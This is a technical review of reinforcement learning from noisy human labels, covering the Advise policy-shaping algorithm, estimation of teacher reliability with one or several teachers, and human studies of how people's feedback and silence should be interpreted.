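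The agent learned faster with the estimate of 1.0 than with the true value, though Griffith and colleagues describe the gain as slight in the short version. The likely reason is that Advise chooses actions in proportion to their probability of being optimal. If an action has an 80% chance of being the best, the agent takes it only 80% of the time, although always taking it would usually earn more in the short run. An inflated estimate makes the agent commit sooner. Earlier commitment may also explain why Action Biasing did best in moderate Pac-Man, since adding 100 points per label is similar to trusting the teacher heavily.

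A high estimate of the teacher's accuracy is risky when labels are few. Suppose the agent has two actions, and its own experience gives the first, which is correct, a probability of 0.9. The teacher then marks the second "right" by mistake. With an estimate of 0.8, the second action's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.31. With an estimate of 0.99, it rises to 0.92, and the agent takes the wrong action almost every time. If the teacher labels half of all actions, a correction will probably follow within a few visits. If the teacher labels only one in a hundred, the agent waits 100 visits on average for the next label, which may also be false.

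Griffith and colleagues warned that overestimating C can lead to a suboptimal policy, especially when labels are very infrequent. In the main paper they still recommended the closest overestimate of the true value, as one of the NIPS reviewers had suggested, but in the short version they recommended only that the estimate be as close as possible. The second recommendation is safer, because the experiment that favoured an overestimate used two tiny games with plentiful labels. Griffith and colleagues left estimating C during training to future work.

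### Labels in states that never repeat

Advise counts labels separately for every state, so it relies on the agent returning to the same states. A robot arm practically never returns to exactly the same state, because its joint angles and speeds vary continuously. Almost every action in almost every state then has a label balance of 0, and the per-action formula gives 0.5, its starting value.

Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, replace the counts with a neural network. Their method, Deep Policy Shaping, takes the state as input and estimates the probability that each action is optimal. These probabilities needn't sum to 1, so several actions can be optimal at once. A label given in one state also changes the estimates in similar states.

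A network needs a loss, a number that measures how badly its output fits each label and that training tries to reduce. Let y be the network's probability that an action is optimal. Ordinary training takes a "right" label as the truth and uses the loss −ln y. Wei and colleagues allow for false labels by using

−ln [ yC + (1 − y)(1 − C) ]

instead. The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing a "right" label, either because the action is optimal and the label is correct, or because the action is not optimal and the label is false. For a "wrong" label, C and 1 − C change places.

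Suppose the network rates an action as almost certainly bad, with y = 0.01, and the teacher marks it "right". The ordinary loss is 4.6. With C = 0.8 the new loss is 1.6, which is close to its maximum and barely changes if y moves a little. Training therefore treats the label as a probable mistake and adjusts the network much less. At C = 1 the new loss equals the ordinary one.

Wei and colleagues say that this loss matches the original policy shaping when states are discrete. Both methods model a single label in the same way, but they treat repeated labels differently. For ten "right" and eight "wrong" labels at C = 0.8, the per-action formula gives 0.94. A network that minimised the loss exactly in that state would give 0.59, because the loss depends on the proportion of "right" labels. After a single "right" label, the formula gives 0.80, but the same network would give 1. With enough labels,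 both approaches lead to the same conclusion, but a network that fits a handful of labels too closely becomes overconfident.

They guard against this in two ways. The network has several sets of outputs on a shared base, which helps it represent uncertainty where labels are scarce. The program also restricts each probability to a band around 0.5 that shrinks by a constant factor at every step, so the labels gradually stop affecting the agent. At the fastest rate they tried, the band halves about every 23,000 steps. This reintroduces a hand-chosen decay rate, much like the constant d that Griffith and colleagues had criticised in the rival methods.

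The main competing method in their experiment was DQN-TAMER (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018), which combines two networks. One is a deep Q-network (DQN), which does Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table. The other predicts the teacher's feedback. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum of the two networks' outputs, and the weight on predicted feedback decays toward zero. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) therefore describes DQN-TAMER as Action Biasing with a learned model of the labels. DQN-TAMER has no parameter for how often the teacher is right.

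Arakawa and colleagues tested DQN-TAMER in a maze and a taxi game with a simulated teacher that responded late, missed some actions and left after 30 episodes. DQN-TAMER did better than a DQN with or without reward shaping, and it kept improving after the teacher left. They also trained a small robot car to get through a real maze using a person's facial expressions as feedback, with a happy expression counted as "right". The software misread about 15% of the expressions, which would correspond to a C of 0.85 if the person's own reactions were all correct. The car learned the maze, but the demonstration had no comparison group.

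Wei and colleagues compared the methods on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm that has to touch a target. They limited it to five actions and gave a reward only when the tip was very close to the target. A previously trained DQN served as the oracle and marked an action "right" if its Q-value was within 2.5% of the best, so more than one action could count as correct. It gave a label every ten steps for the first 10,000 steps, or about 1,000 labels. The program flipped each label with a fixed probability, and Deep Policy Shaping was given the true error rate.

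They ran the comparison twice, first using the best of ten randomly drawn settings for each method and then averaging over 100 random settings, because a user with limited patience for labelling can't tune much. The table gives the change in total reward relative to a DQN without labels, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Correct labels | Deep Policy Shaping, best setting | DQN-TAMER, best setting | Deep Policy Shaping, random settings | DQN-TAMER, random settings |
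|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +35%* | +25%* | +16%* | +5% |
| 75% | +15%* | +1% | +4% | +1% |
| 60% | +6% | +11%* | −2% | −6%* |

The two methods differed significantly from each other in only two cases, with perfect labels under random settings and with 75% correct labels under the best setting. Deep Policy Shaping was ahead in both. (For the latter case, the paper also reports an overall test across all three methods that just missed significance, at p = 0.054. The same value appears for the random settings at 75%, so it may be a copying error.)

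The results for the best settings probably overstate how well both methods work, since each had ten tries and the plain DQN had one fixed setting. They are also noisy. DQN-TAMER gained more with 60% correct labels than with 75%, which better teaching can't explain. The averages over random settings are more informative for someone who can't tune. In those averages, with 60% correct labels, Deep Policy Shaping ended slightly below learning without labels, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.70), while DQN-TAMER did significantly worse than learning without labels.

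Information theory limits how much the program could gain from labels that were correct 60% of the time. A yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit of information if it is always correct, 0.19 bits if it is correct with probability 0.75, and 0.029 bits at 0.6. A thousand labels at 60% therefore contain no more information than about 29 perfect ones. Knowing the error rate lets the program weigh the labels properly, but it doesn't recover the information lost to errors.

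*CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) tries to correct for false labels while training an agent that learns only from labels, with no reward from the environment. A second network, trained beforehand on a small set of labels known to be correct, picks out the labels that fit its predictions worst. The program discards some of these and reverses others. In three simulated tasks, the agent learned with up to 40% of its labels false. The teacher is a program with an expert policy whose labels flip independently at a known rate, much as in Griffith and colleagues' 2013 work, although Li and colleagues present the method as learning from a non-optimal teacher. An older method without any filter could also learn to balance a pole at 40% false labels if the supply of labels was unlimited. This agrees with the claim of Griffith and colleagues that any consistency above one half is enough in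 the long run.

### What a simulated teacher can show about people

The scores in the 2013 comparison come from 4.8 million episodes (four methods, two games, four settings, 500 runs and 300 episodes per run). No group of people could watch that many games. In *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) note that people also learn from one experiment to the next, which biases any comparison between methods, while a program can start afresh each time. A simulated teacher also lets researchers change the error rate and hold everything else constant, which let Griffith and colleagues show that the best number of points in Action Biasing depends on C.

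An oracle with random errors satisfies the independence assumption by construction. An experiment with such an oracle can show that Advise uses labels efficiently if errors are random, but not whether people's errors are random. Bignold and colleagues recommend simulated users only for preliminary tests, and one of their principles is that a simulated user shouldn't give information that the intended user would not. The 2013 oracle fits this principle poorly because, at C = 0.8, it marks the same obvious winning move "wrong" one time in five on average, whereas a person who understands the move will probably approve of it every time and make their errors in positions they find confusing.

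Other simulated teachers differ from people in other ways. In the maze and taxi games, Arakawa and colleagues' simulated teacher praised any move that reduced the distance to the goal, counted in grid squares and ignoring walls. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* questions whether such labels are representative, because people tend to praise more than they criticise, respond to the learner's current behaviour and change over time. Bignold and colleagues list other differences, for example that an adviser may know only one part of a problem and comment mainly on that part. A single value of C can't describe such an adviser, and even the average value for a real person is unknown until someone measures it.

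## Errors at an unknown rate, and several teachers at once

A practical method has to estimate C while the agent trains, because a designer who had a list of correct actions to check a teacher's labels against would hardly need the teacher. Yamagata and colleagues extended Advise to do this for several teachers at once, each with a different C. Their method uses evidence besides the labels, because labels alone aren't always enough to estimate a teacher's reliability.

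### Whether labels alone can reveal C

Suppose a state has two actions, up and down, and up is optimal. A teacher with C = 0.8 labels both many times, so up receives "right" 80% of the time and down 20%. If down is optimal instead and the teacher is inverted, with C = 0.2, the percentages are the same, because this teacher labels each action correctly only 20% of the time. The agent therefore can't determine which teacher it has or which action is best, however many labels it receives.

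With four actions the two cases differ, provided that only one action is optimal. At C = 0.8, one action receives "right" 80% of the time and the other three 20%. At C = 0.2, one action receives it 20% of the time and the other three 80%. If the teacher labels all four equally often, the overall share of "right" labels is

[ C + 3(1 − C) ] / 4,

which comes to 0.35 for the reliable teacher and 0.65 for the inverted one. (Yamagata and colleagues don't give this calculation, but it follows from their model.)

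The result depends entirely on the assumption of one optimal action. Suppose that three of the four actions are equally good, and that a teacher with C = 0.8 labels each of them "right" 80% of the time and the fourth 20%. An inverted teacher with C = 0.2 would produce the same pattern if only the fourth action were optimal. A program that assumes one right answer and has no other evidence will therefore treat the teacher as inverted and pick the only bad action. If two of the four actions are good, the labels fit C = 0.65 with a good action as the best one and C = 0.35 with a bad action as the best one equally well.

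A similar contrast between two options and several appears outside reinforcement learning. *REALM* (2026) presents a method for fine-tuning language models on answers from annotators of unknown reliability. On four question sets with more than two possible answers, the method estimated a good annotator's reliability at 0.81 to 0.99, when the true value was 0.9. On a set with two possible answers, it estimated 0.28.

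### Estimating C from the agent's own experience

Yamagata and colleagues' second source of evidence is the policy π_R, which the agent learns from the game's points. If the agent has found that moving up leads to pellets, a teacher who keeps praising that move is probably reliable.

Their method treats "this action is optimal" as a hidden variable, a fact that affects the labels but that nobody observes. It then applies expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between two steps. In the first step, the program takes its current estimate of C and computes P₁, the probability that the action is optimal. As in Advise, this probability combines the labels with the agent's own policy. In the second step, it computes a new estimate,

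C_new = ( P₁h⁺ + P₀h⁻ ) / ( h⁺ + h⁻ ),

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels on the action and P₀ = 1 − P₁. A "right" is a correct label if the action is optimal, and a "wrong" is correct if it isn't, so the top line is the expected number of correct labels. The program repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing or it reaches a set limit.

Suppose the teacher has marked up "right" eight times and "wrong" twice and has never labelled down, and the agent's own policy gives up a probability of 0.7. The program starts at C = 0.5, where labels have no weight, so P₁ is simply 0.7. The first update gives

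( 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 ) / 10 = 0.62.

At C = 0.62 the labels do count. P₁ rises to 0.98, the second update gives 0.79, and the third gives 0.80. (For simplicity, the example uses one estimate of C for the whole state, while the published algorithm keeps one for each action.)

If the agent's policy had instead assigned a probability of 0.3 to the action "up", the same ten labels would have produced estimates of 0.38, 0.21 and then 0.20. With a probability of exactly 0.5, the estimate would have stayed at 0.5 forever. So the agent's experience determines whether the program treats this teacher as reliable or inverted. Early in training the agent has little experience, and wherever it prefers the wrong action, a good teacher looks inverted.

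Estimates from single states are also crude. After one "right" label, the updates in the two-action example drive the estimate all the way to 1 if the agent already favours the action, and to 0 if it doesn't. Yamagata and colleagues therefore keep a running average for each teacher over the states and actions that the agent experiences:

C ← C + α [ C(s, a) − C ], with α = λ(s, a) / ( λ(s, a) + λ ).

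Here C(s, a) is the estimate from one state and action, λ(s, a) is its weight, and λ is the weight built up so far. If the average is 0.60 with a weight of 30, and a new estimate is 0.80 with a weight of 10, then α is 0.25 and the average moves to 0.65. The program also multiplies the old weight by 0.98 at each step. This keeps α from shrinking almost to zero, so the average can still change if the teacher improves or gets tired.

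The weight of a new estimate is the number of labels in the state multiplied by the sum of the absolute Q-values there. Yamagata and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the Q-values start at or near zero. Even then the measure is rough, because a collision with the ghost changes a Q-value about fifty times as much as eating a pellet does but is hardly fifty times as informative about the best move.

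### Adding up the teachers

With an estimate of C for each teacher, the program multiplies the teachers' label policies together, just as Advise multiplies the label policy by the agent's own. In the softmax form, this becomes a weighted vote:

π_F(a) ∝ e^( w₁Δ₁(a) + w₂Δ₂(a) + … ), with wₙ = ln( Cₙ / (1 − Cₙ) ).

A teacher with C = 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, and one with C = 0.6 has a weight of 0.41. It therefore takes six of the weaker teachers to outvote one of the stronger.

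At C = 0.2 the weight is −1.39, the same size as at C = 0.8 but with the opposite sign. A "wrong" from this teacher multiplies the odds that an action is optimal by 4, as a "right" does from a teacher with C = 0.8. A label has only two values, so if one is usually false, the other is usually true. Once the program has estimated C, a teacher who has mixed up the two buttons is therefore as useful as one who hasn't. At C = 0.5 the weight is zero because the labels are random, and reversing them recovers no information.

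The teachers needn't be people. Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback*, used an earlier version of the method in a house fitted with sensors. The agent ran on a wristband that had to recognise what its wearer was doing, and every five seconds it chose between a cheap analysis of the wearer's movements and one that used more power. An infrared motion sensor and a set of depth cameras acted as two teachers of unknown reliability. Using recordings of ten people, the agent learned faster than plain Q-learning and ended with a higher reward. It had only two actions, so labels alone could not have shown whether a sensor was reliable or inverted. (The printed formula for combining teachers leaves out a denominator. Taken literally, it would make the agent less likely to take an action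 that a reliable teacher had praised. The 2021 formula corrects this.)

### The eight-teacher experiment

In 2021 Yamagata and colleagues tested the method on the five-by-five Pac-Man game. Eight simulated teachers had values of C spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. Each labelled an action with probability 0.2, so the agent received 1.6 labels per move on average. An oracle trained by Q-learning for 10,000 episodes supplied the correct answers, and the program flipped each teacher's labels at that teacher's error rate. The researchers averaged the results over 200 runs of 2,000 episodes each.

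The agent that estimated each teacher's C collected clearly more reward than an agent that assumed C = 0.8 for every teacher, and more than an agent without labels. All eight estimates converged to the true values.

Labels carry far more information when the program can tell the teachers apart. The teachers' average C is 0.55, so if the program has no record of who gave a label, the label is correct only 55% of the time and carries at most 0.007 bits. One label from each teacher, on eight different moves, then carries about 0.06 bits in total. If the program has each teacher's C and a record of who gave each label, the same eight labels carry about 1.4 bits, about 24 times as much. The two inverted teachers, with C values of 0.2 and 0.3, supply more than a quarter of the 1.4 bits.

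Yamagata and colleagues also ran each kind of teacher alone. The agent learned faster the further the teacher's C was from 0.5, and teachers at 0.2 and 0.8 helped about equally. When the program instead assumed a C of 0.8 throughout, it performed much worse if that value was wrong. The damage was more severe than in the 2013 tests, where the assumed value was always on the correct side of 0.5.

As in the 2013 tests, the simulated teachers made independent errors at a constant rate, so the results don't show how well the estimation would work with people.

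*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) changes how the program estimates reliability. The 2021 method compares each teacher separately with the agent's experience. The newer method jointly estimates every teacher's C and the best action in every state, so a teacher's labels also help judge the other teachers. It keeps a probability distribution for each C instead of a single number, which makes it less sensitive to a handful of labels.

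The program also starts by assuming that teachers are mostly right, as if each had already given 90 correct labels and 10 false ones. This helps rule out the inverted interpretation, but it makes the program slow to detect a teacher who really is inverted. Even if the program could check every new label, a teacher with C = 0.3 would have to give 200 labels before the estimate of C fell to 0.5.

In Pac-Man, the agent that estimated C did well whether the true value was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. An agent that assumed C was 0.8 did best when that was true and poorly otherwise. A designer who knows C is therefore better off using the known value than having the agent estimate it.

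Erskine and colleagues then had the agent request labels on the actions it was least certain about. They tested this in a simulator of type 1 diabetes with five simulated teachers, one of them with C = 0.3. For a virtual adult, blood glucose stayed in the target range 61% of the time without labels, 80% with labels on randomly chosen actions and 89% with labels on the uncertain ones. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from estimating the teachers' reliability, because both agents that received labels estimated it. Erskine and colleagues left tests with real people to future work.

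### Judging teachers by one another

Researchers estimated annotators' error rates long before Advise. Erskine and colleagues trace the idea to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 used expectation-maximisation to estimate the true answers and each annotator's errors at the same time. The method has no correct answers to check against, so it compares the annotators' answers with one another.

Three teachers are enough to show why this can work. Suppose they label the same moves, half of them good, and err independently. The first two agree on 74% of the moves, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. Two teachers agree when both are correct or both are wrong, so for any pair

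2 × agreement − 1 = (2C₁ − 1)(2C₂ − 1).

The left side comes to 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12 for the three pairs. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of 2C − 1 for the first teacher. If 2C − 1 is 0.8, the first teacher has C = 0.9, and the other two have C = 0.8 and 0.6. But the square root could also be −0.8, which gives C = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for the three teachers. The agreement rates therefore determine how informative each teacher is, but not whether all three are reversed.

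Dawid and Skene gave each annotator a separate error rate for each true answer, and later versions, such as Raykar and colleagues' in 2010, added prior beliefs about accuracy. Separate rates would describe a lenient teacher, who approves of too many bad moves, better than a single C does. Sahni, Harrison and colleagues added separate rates to Advise in *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, but fixed them in advance, with a 0.7 chance of "right" for an optimal action and 0.2 for any other.

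If the environment gives no reward, researchers usually rule out the reversed solution by assuming that most teachers are better than chance. *MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) states this assumption explicitly. Its method combines labels from several teachers into one reward, starting with a vote weighted by trust and shifting toward Bayes' rule as it gathers evidence about each teacher. Trust in a teacher rises when their label matches the combined result, and rises more when that result is lopsided.

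Guo and colleagues tested this with 50 simulated teachers who each answered about 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The combined method was usually the most accurate, and its advantage over plain voting grew as the teachers differed more in skill. When all the teachers were equally accurate, at a rate below 75%, plain voting did slightly better because there were no differences in skill to learn.

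Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, tested what happens when the majority assumption fails. Their teachers say which of two stretches of behaviour is better. The program learns a reward function along with a trust value for each teacher. The trust value is positive for a reliable teacher, near zero for a random one and negative for an inverted one. Reversing the sign of the reward function and of every trust value leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, if the teachers' comparisons overlap enough, this reversal is the only ambiguity that affects behaviour.

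Their program chooses between the two solutions by starting with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero, so the first updates follow the majority. It found the correct solution in all 200 runs with three reliable teachers and one inverted teacher, and the reversed solution every time with one reliable teacher and three inverted ones. With ten teachers, it was right about 99% of the time when reliable teachers outnumbered inverted ones, and close to chance when the numbers were equal. Starting from a large random reward instead of zero cut the success rate with three reliable teachers and one inverted teacher from 100% to 36%.

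They also found some evidence that an inverted teacher is more useful than a random one. In a simulated walking task with 500 comparisons, a group of two reliable teachers, two random ones and one inverted one produced a score of 533. Replacing the inverted teacher with a third random one lowered the score to 263. The researchers ran each setup only five times, and the advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. The advantage also depends on the teacher being consistently wrong. When a teacher reversed its answers only a quarter or half of the time, the program mostly ignored it.

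### When teachers share a misconception

The teachers in all these simulations err independently, but real teachers may have learned from the same source or find the same situations confusing. Suppose five people label moves in a game. Three share a misconception that makes them mislabel the same fifth of the moves, and they label the rest correctly. The other two make random errors on one label in ten. The true value of C is therefore 0.8 for each of the three and 0.9 for each of the other two.

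A method of the Dawid–Skene type rates the three worse teachers as perfect and the two better ones as less reliable. The three always agree with one another, so the best fit to the labels comes from taking their shared answer as the truth and estimating C = 1 for each of them. The other two match that answer only 74% of the time, so their estimates come out at 0.74. Any rule that rewards agreement with the majority has this weakness, including an earlier one by Donmez and colleagues that *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) describes.

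The 2021 method of Yamagata and colleagues is better protected, because it estimates each teacher's reliability from what the agent has learned from reward. With enough experience, its estimates should reach 0.8 and 0.9. But even with correct estimates, the product rule still counts the three shared errors as three independent pieces of evidence.

When the three wrongly believe that a bad move is the best, they add 3 × 1.39 = 4.16 to the log odds that it is optimal each time all five teachers label it. The other two subtract only 3.52 on average, because they are occasionally wrong too. The bad move therefore gains 0.64 per round, and after ten rounds the labels have multiplied the odds that it is optimal by about 600. If the program modelled the three as always judging alike, it would count them as one teacher, and the two better teachers would easily outvote them.

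The game's reward can still correct the mistake if the mistake loses enough points. At the temperature of 1.5 that Yamagata and colleagues used, odds of 600 to 1 offset a Q-value difference of about 10 points. An agent that has learned that the bad move leads to the ghost will avoid it despite the labels. If the bad move only wastes two steps, the agent will follow the teachers, and further labels will strengthen the error.

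Other methods decide from moment to moment whether to follow a teacher, without estimating an error rate. *Explore, Exploit or Listen* (Lin, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) uses a simulated teacher to advise an agent in a copy of the game Minecraft. The agent relies on advice more when its own network predicts rewards poorly, and less when the advice has often differed from its own choices. This second check is meant to catch unreliable teachers, but an untrained agent will also disagree with a good one. When the advice was always correct, the check slightly slowed learning. If a teacher consistently advises the opposite of what is correct, the agent learns to ignore the advice, although reversing it would be useful.

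*AC-Teach* (Kurenkov, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2019) evaluates each suggested action instead of rating the teachers. The teachers are several programs, each able to solve only part of a task, that propose actions to a simulated robot. A network trained on the task's reward estimates how good each proposal is and how uncertain that estimate is, and the robot usually takes the most promising one. A teacher who is useful in only one part of the task can therefore still help there. Agreement among teachers adds no weight, so three that propose the same bad action count for no more than one. But the network has to learn from reward which proposals are good, so early in training, when advice would help most, its estimates are a poor basis for choosing among them.

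## What people mean by "right", "wrong" and silence

An estimate of C depends on what counts as a correct label. Advise assumes that "right" picks out the single optimal action in a state, that silence carries no information, and that a label's meaning doesn't change as the agent improves. A simulated teacher is programmed to follow these rules, but people often don't, and in one experiment departing from them made people better teachers.

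### Twenty-six people and an oracle

Cederborg and colleagues tested policy shaping on Pac-Man with 26 volunteers from a university campus. They predicted that people would teach well, but not as well as an oracle.

Each volunteer played the game for five minutes and practised labelling on one video. They then watched two more videos, on two different boards, and pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". In these videos, the researchers played the game, sometimes winning and sometimes dying. Pac-Man paused briefly after each move, giving the viewer time to respond. Everyone judged the same moves, so any difference in how well an agent learned had to come from the labels, not from the situations each teacher saw.

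To build the oracle, the researchers ran Q-learning until it found a policy that always won. The oracle marked a move "right" if this policy would have made it and "wrong" if not. It stayed silent about any move the Q-learning run had never tried in that state.

For each set of labels, a fresh Q-learning agent played 1,000 games, with the per-action formula guiding its choices and C set to 0.7. The agent had all the labels from the start. Q-learning eventually masters these boards even without a teacher, so the researchers compared average scores over the 1,000 games, which are higher when the agent learns sooner.

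| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, open instructions | 462 | 413 |

The oracle added 18 points on each board, while people added 36 on one and 59 on the other. The published margins of error for people are about 1 and 4 points, but they were calculated as if each of the 30 learning runs per volunteer came from a different volunteer. Even if all the variation came from differences between the 26 people, the margins would be about 6 and 22 points, and people would still beat the oracle on both boards.

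Cederborg and colleagues went through the oracle's labels and found clearly bad ones in a number of states. The oracle had marked moves "wrong" that were part of another way to win, because its own policy went a different way, whereas a person who sees two good routes can approve of both. The oracle's labels still helped, because they were reliable where only one move made sense, such as an escape from the ghost, and it never labelled walking into the ghost "right".

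This is probably the main reason people did better, though it may not be the only one. The paper doesn't report how often the oracle was silent, so some of the gap could come from the number of labels rather than their quality.

### Agreeing with one expert and being right

The oracle never contradicted itself, and every label it gave agreed with its own policy, which always won. Its feedback was therefore expert-consistent in the strict sense, with C = 1. But it labeled some winning moves as bad, and those labels were false in the ordinary sense.

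The same measure makes a good human teacher look unreliable. Suppose two moves in some state win equally well, and a person marks both "right". A designer who checks these labels against the oracle's policy will count one of them as an error. If most states were like this, the designer would estimate C at about 0.5 and conclude the labels were uninformative.

The 2013 games had no ties for the best move, so this problem couldn't arise there. Griffith and colleagues told a reviewer that they expected a person to choose one action far more often than the others, even where several are optimal. That may be true of someone playing the game, but the volunteers were judging moves someone else had made, and a person can recognise a good move that they wouldn't have chosen.

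The labels also had a weaker meaning in this study than in the original model. The keys stood for "correct action" and "bad action", and a move can be less than optimal without being bad. Cederborg and colleagues defend policy shaping on the grounds that people give good evaluations to good actions and bad evaluations to bad ones. The per-action formula they use fits this meaning because it lets any number of actions be good. In the version that allows only one optimal action per state, praise for a second action would have counted against the first.

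### Two instructions about silence

The volunteers stayed silent on about 30% of the moves. Cederborg and colleagues wanted to know what this silence meant and whether instructions could change its meaning. After the first round of labelling, they told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and to press "bad" whenever it could have done better and "correct" only when they were sure it had taken the best action. The other half were told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better, and to press "correct" when it played reasonably well and "bad" only for a serious mistake. Both groups then labelled the same two videos again, mirrored left to right so that they looked new.

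Labels from people who treated silence as approval gave average scores of 447 and 371, well below the 462 and 413 from the open instructions. Labels from people who treated silence as criticism gave 459 and 410, almost as high as with the open instructions.

One possible explanation is that Advise discards silence, so the agent never receives approval that a teacher expresses by saying nothing. But the instructions also changed what the two keys meant. The lower-scoring group pressed "correct" for the best action and "bad" for anything less, which is almost exactly how the original model defines the labels, and scored within three points of the oracle on both boards. The higher-scoring group approved any reasonable move. This fits the earlier explanation that an agent learns faster from a teacher who doesn't discourage good alternatives. It isn't proof, because the meanings of silence and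 the keys changed together, and each group had only 13 people.

The researchers also kept the labels fixed and changed how the agent treated silence. Counting each silence as a "right" raised the scores on both boards, even with labels from the people who had been told that silence meant criticism.

Cederborg and colleagues found that counting silence as approval helps the agent whatever the silent viewer was thinking, because it makes the agent imitate the video a little. The benefit therefore does not by itself show that people mean approval when they say nothing. They made up one set of labels that called every move in the videos good and another that called every move bad. The agent learned significantly better from the first set, although neither contained any judgement. The moves in the videos came from people who were trying to win, and they were much better than random moves, which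 almost always get Pac-Man killed. If the video shows one of four possible moves in a state and that move counts as "right", an agent with no experience takes it 32% of the time instead of 25%.

A video of bad play would probably have reversed the result. Cederborg and colleagues suggested testing other games and having the agent learn whether each teacher's silence means that an action was acceptable, that it was poor, or nothing at all.

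### Inferring what a teacher's silence means

By then other researchers had introduced an algorithm of this kind in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) tested it at length in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*. The idea came from dog training. Many trainers give treats for good behaviour and rarely punish, so their dogs can learn something from not getting a treat.

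In their model the teacher first decides whether the action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε, so 1 − ε corresponds to C. The teacher then decides whether to respond. After an action they think correct, they stay silent with probability μ₊, and after one they think incorrect, with probability μ₋. The probability of silence is therefore

(1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ after a correct action, and

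εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ after an incorrect one.

A teacher who mostly gives praise might have μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. Silence then follows 14% of correct actions and 86% of incorrect ones, so each silence divides the odds that the action was correct by about 6. A "right" multiplies those odds by 19 and a "wrong" divides them by 19. The factor of 19 depends only on ε, while the factor for silence also depends on the teacher's habits, μ₊ and μ₋.

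The algorithm, strategy-aware Bayesian learning or SABL, needs only one more term than Advise. The log of each action's probability rises or falls with

wΔ + βn, with w = ln( (1 − ε)/ε ),

where n is the number of times the action met with silence and β is the log of the ratio between the two silence probabilities. For the teacher above, w is 2.94 and β is −1.82. If the teacher is equally likely to stay silent after good and bad actions, β is zero, and the formula becomes the version of Advise with one optimal action. SABL learns from the teacher alone, though, with no reward from the environment. It also counts only the last label a person gives for an action, so they can correct a slip.

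SABL needs the teacher's habits as an input. A second version, inferring-SABL (I-SABL), estimates them by expectation-maximisation, which Yamagata and colleagues also used to estimate C. Once explicit labels have made the correct action clear in some states, the program can check whether silence in those states usually followed correct or incorrect actions. It then uses that result to interpret silence in other states.

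Loftin and colleagues first tested the programs with volunteers recruited from a university and from online groups of dog trainers. Volunteers taught a cartoon dog in the middle of the screen to run toward rats that appeared at 12 points around the edge. In 93 of the 227 training sessions, people responded to most actions, whether correct or incorrect. In 125, they usually praised correct actions and ignored incorrect ones. In 6, they usually punished incorrect actions and ignored correct ones, and in the remaining 3 they rarely responded at all.

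In the first study, SABL treated silence as meaningless, so the study effectively tested Advise's way of counting labels without the game's points. Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two programs that converted each label to +1 or −1 and took the action with the highest average. One ignored silence and the other counted it as zero. Of 126 participants, 71 completed at least one session. SABL reached a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the other two.

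The second study compared SABL with I-SABL in a smaller group, with 26 people completing a session. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions and SABL in only 23%. SABL's success rate had fallen by more than half since the first study. A likely reason is that a much larger share of the teachers had experience training dogs. These teachers tended to give praise and ignore mistakes, so SABL discarded much of what they were communicating.

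The habits of this group aren't typical of people in general. Loftin and colleagues repeated the task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small jobs for pay, and showed the learner as a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. Workers labelled both good and bad actions in 86% of 519 sessions, and mostly gave praise in 11%. They didn't treat the dog and the robot significantly differently. In later sessions the dog cried out when punished, and the share of people who mostly gave praise was somewhat higher, but the difference could have been due to chance.

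The meaning of silence depends on the teacher, so assuming a fixed meaning can seriously hurt learning. Loftin and colleagues measured this effect with simulated teachers on a 15-by-15 grid, where the program had to identify which of 192 policies was being taught. The table gives the average number of steps it took.

| Teacher's habit | I-SABL | SABL, ignores silence | SABL, expects mostly praise | SABL, expects mostly criticism |
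|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels both kinds of action | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Mostly praises | 69 | 153 | 65 | usually failed |
| Mostly criticises | 76 | 191 | usually failed | 51 |

Advise ignores silence, which is a cautious choice. When a teacher used silence to communicate, this slowed learning by more than half, but the program still found the answer. A program designed for teachers with the opposite habit treated each silence after a mistake as approval, and in most runs it never learned the policy. I-SABL performed nearly as well as the program with the correct assumption in two of the three cases.

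In these studies, volunteers gave the wrong label 8.5% of the time and Mechanical Turk workers in the first paid study did so 3.4% of the time, which correspond to C values of about 0.92 and 0.97. Both are far above the 0.7 that Cederborg and colleagues assumed, but the task was easy because people could see where the rat was coming from. In a harder task, people might make more errors, and different kinds of errors.

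### Praise that stops when the learner improves

I-SABL assumes that a teacher's habits stay the same throughout a session. This was true of 85% of sessions in the first volunteer study. The most common change was from ignoring mistakes to punishing them. One participant explained that they let mistakes go while the dog was new to the task and began to punish them once it had learned what to do. This teacher's silence after a mistake early in the session reflected patience, but their silence later on was closer to approval.

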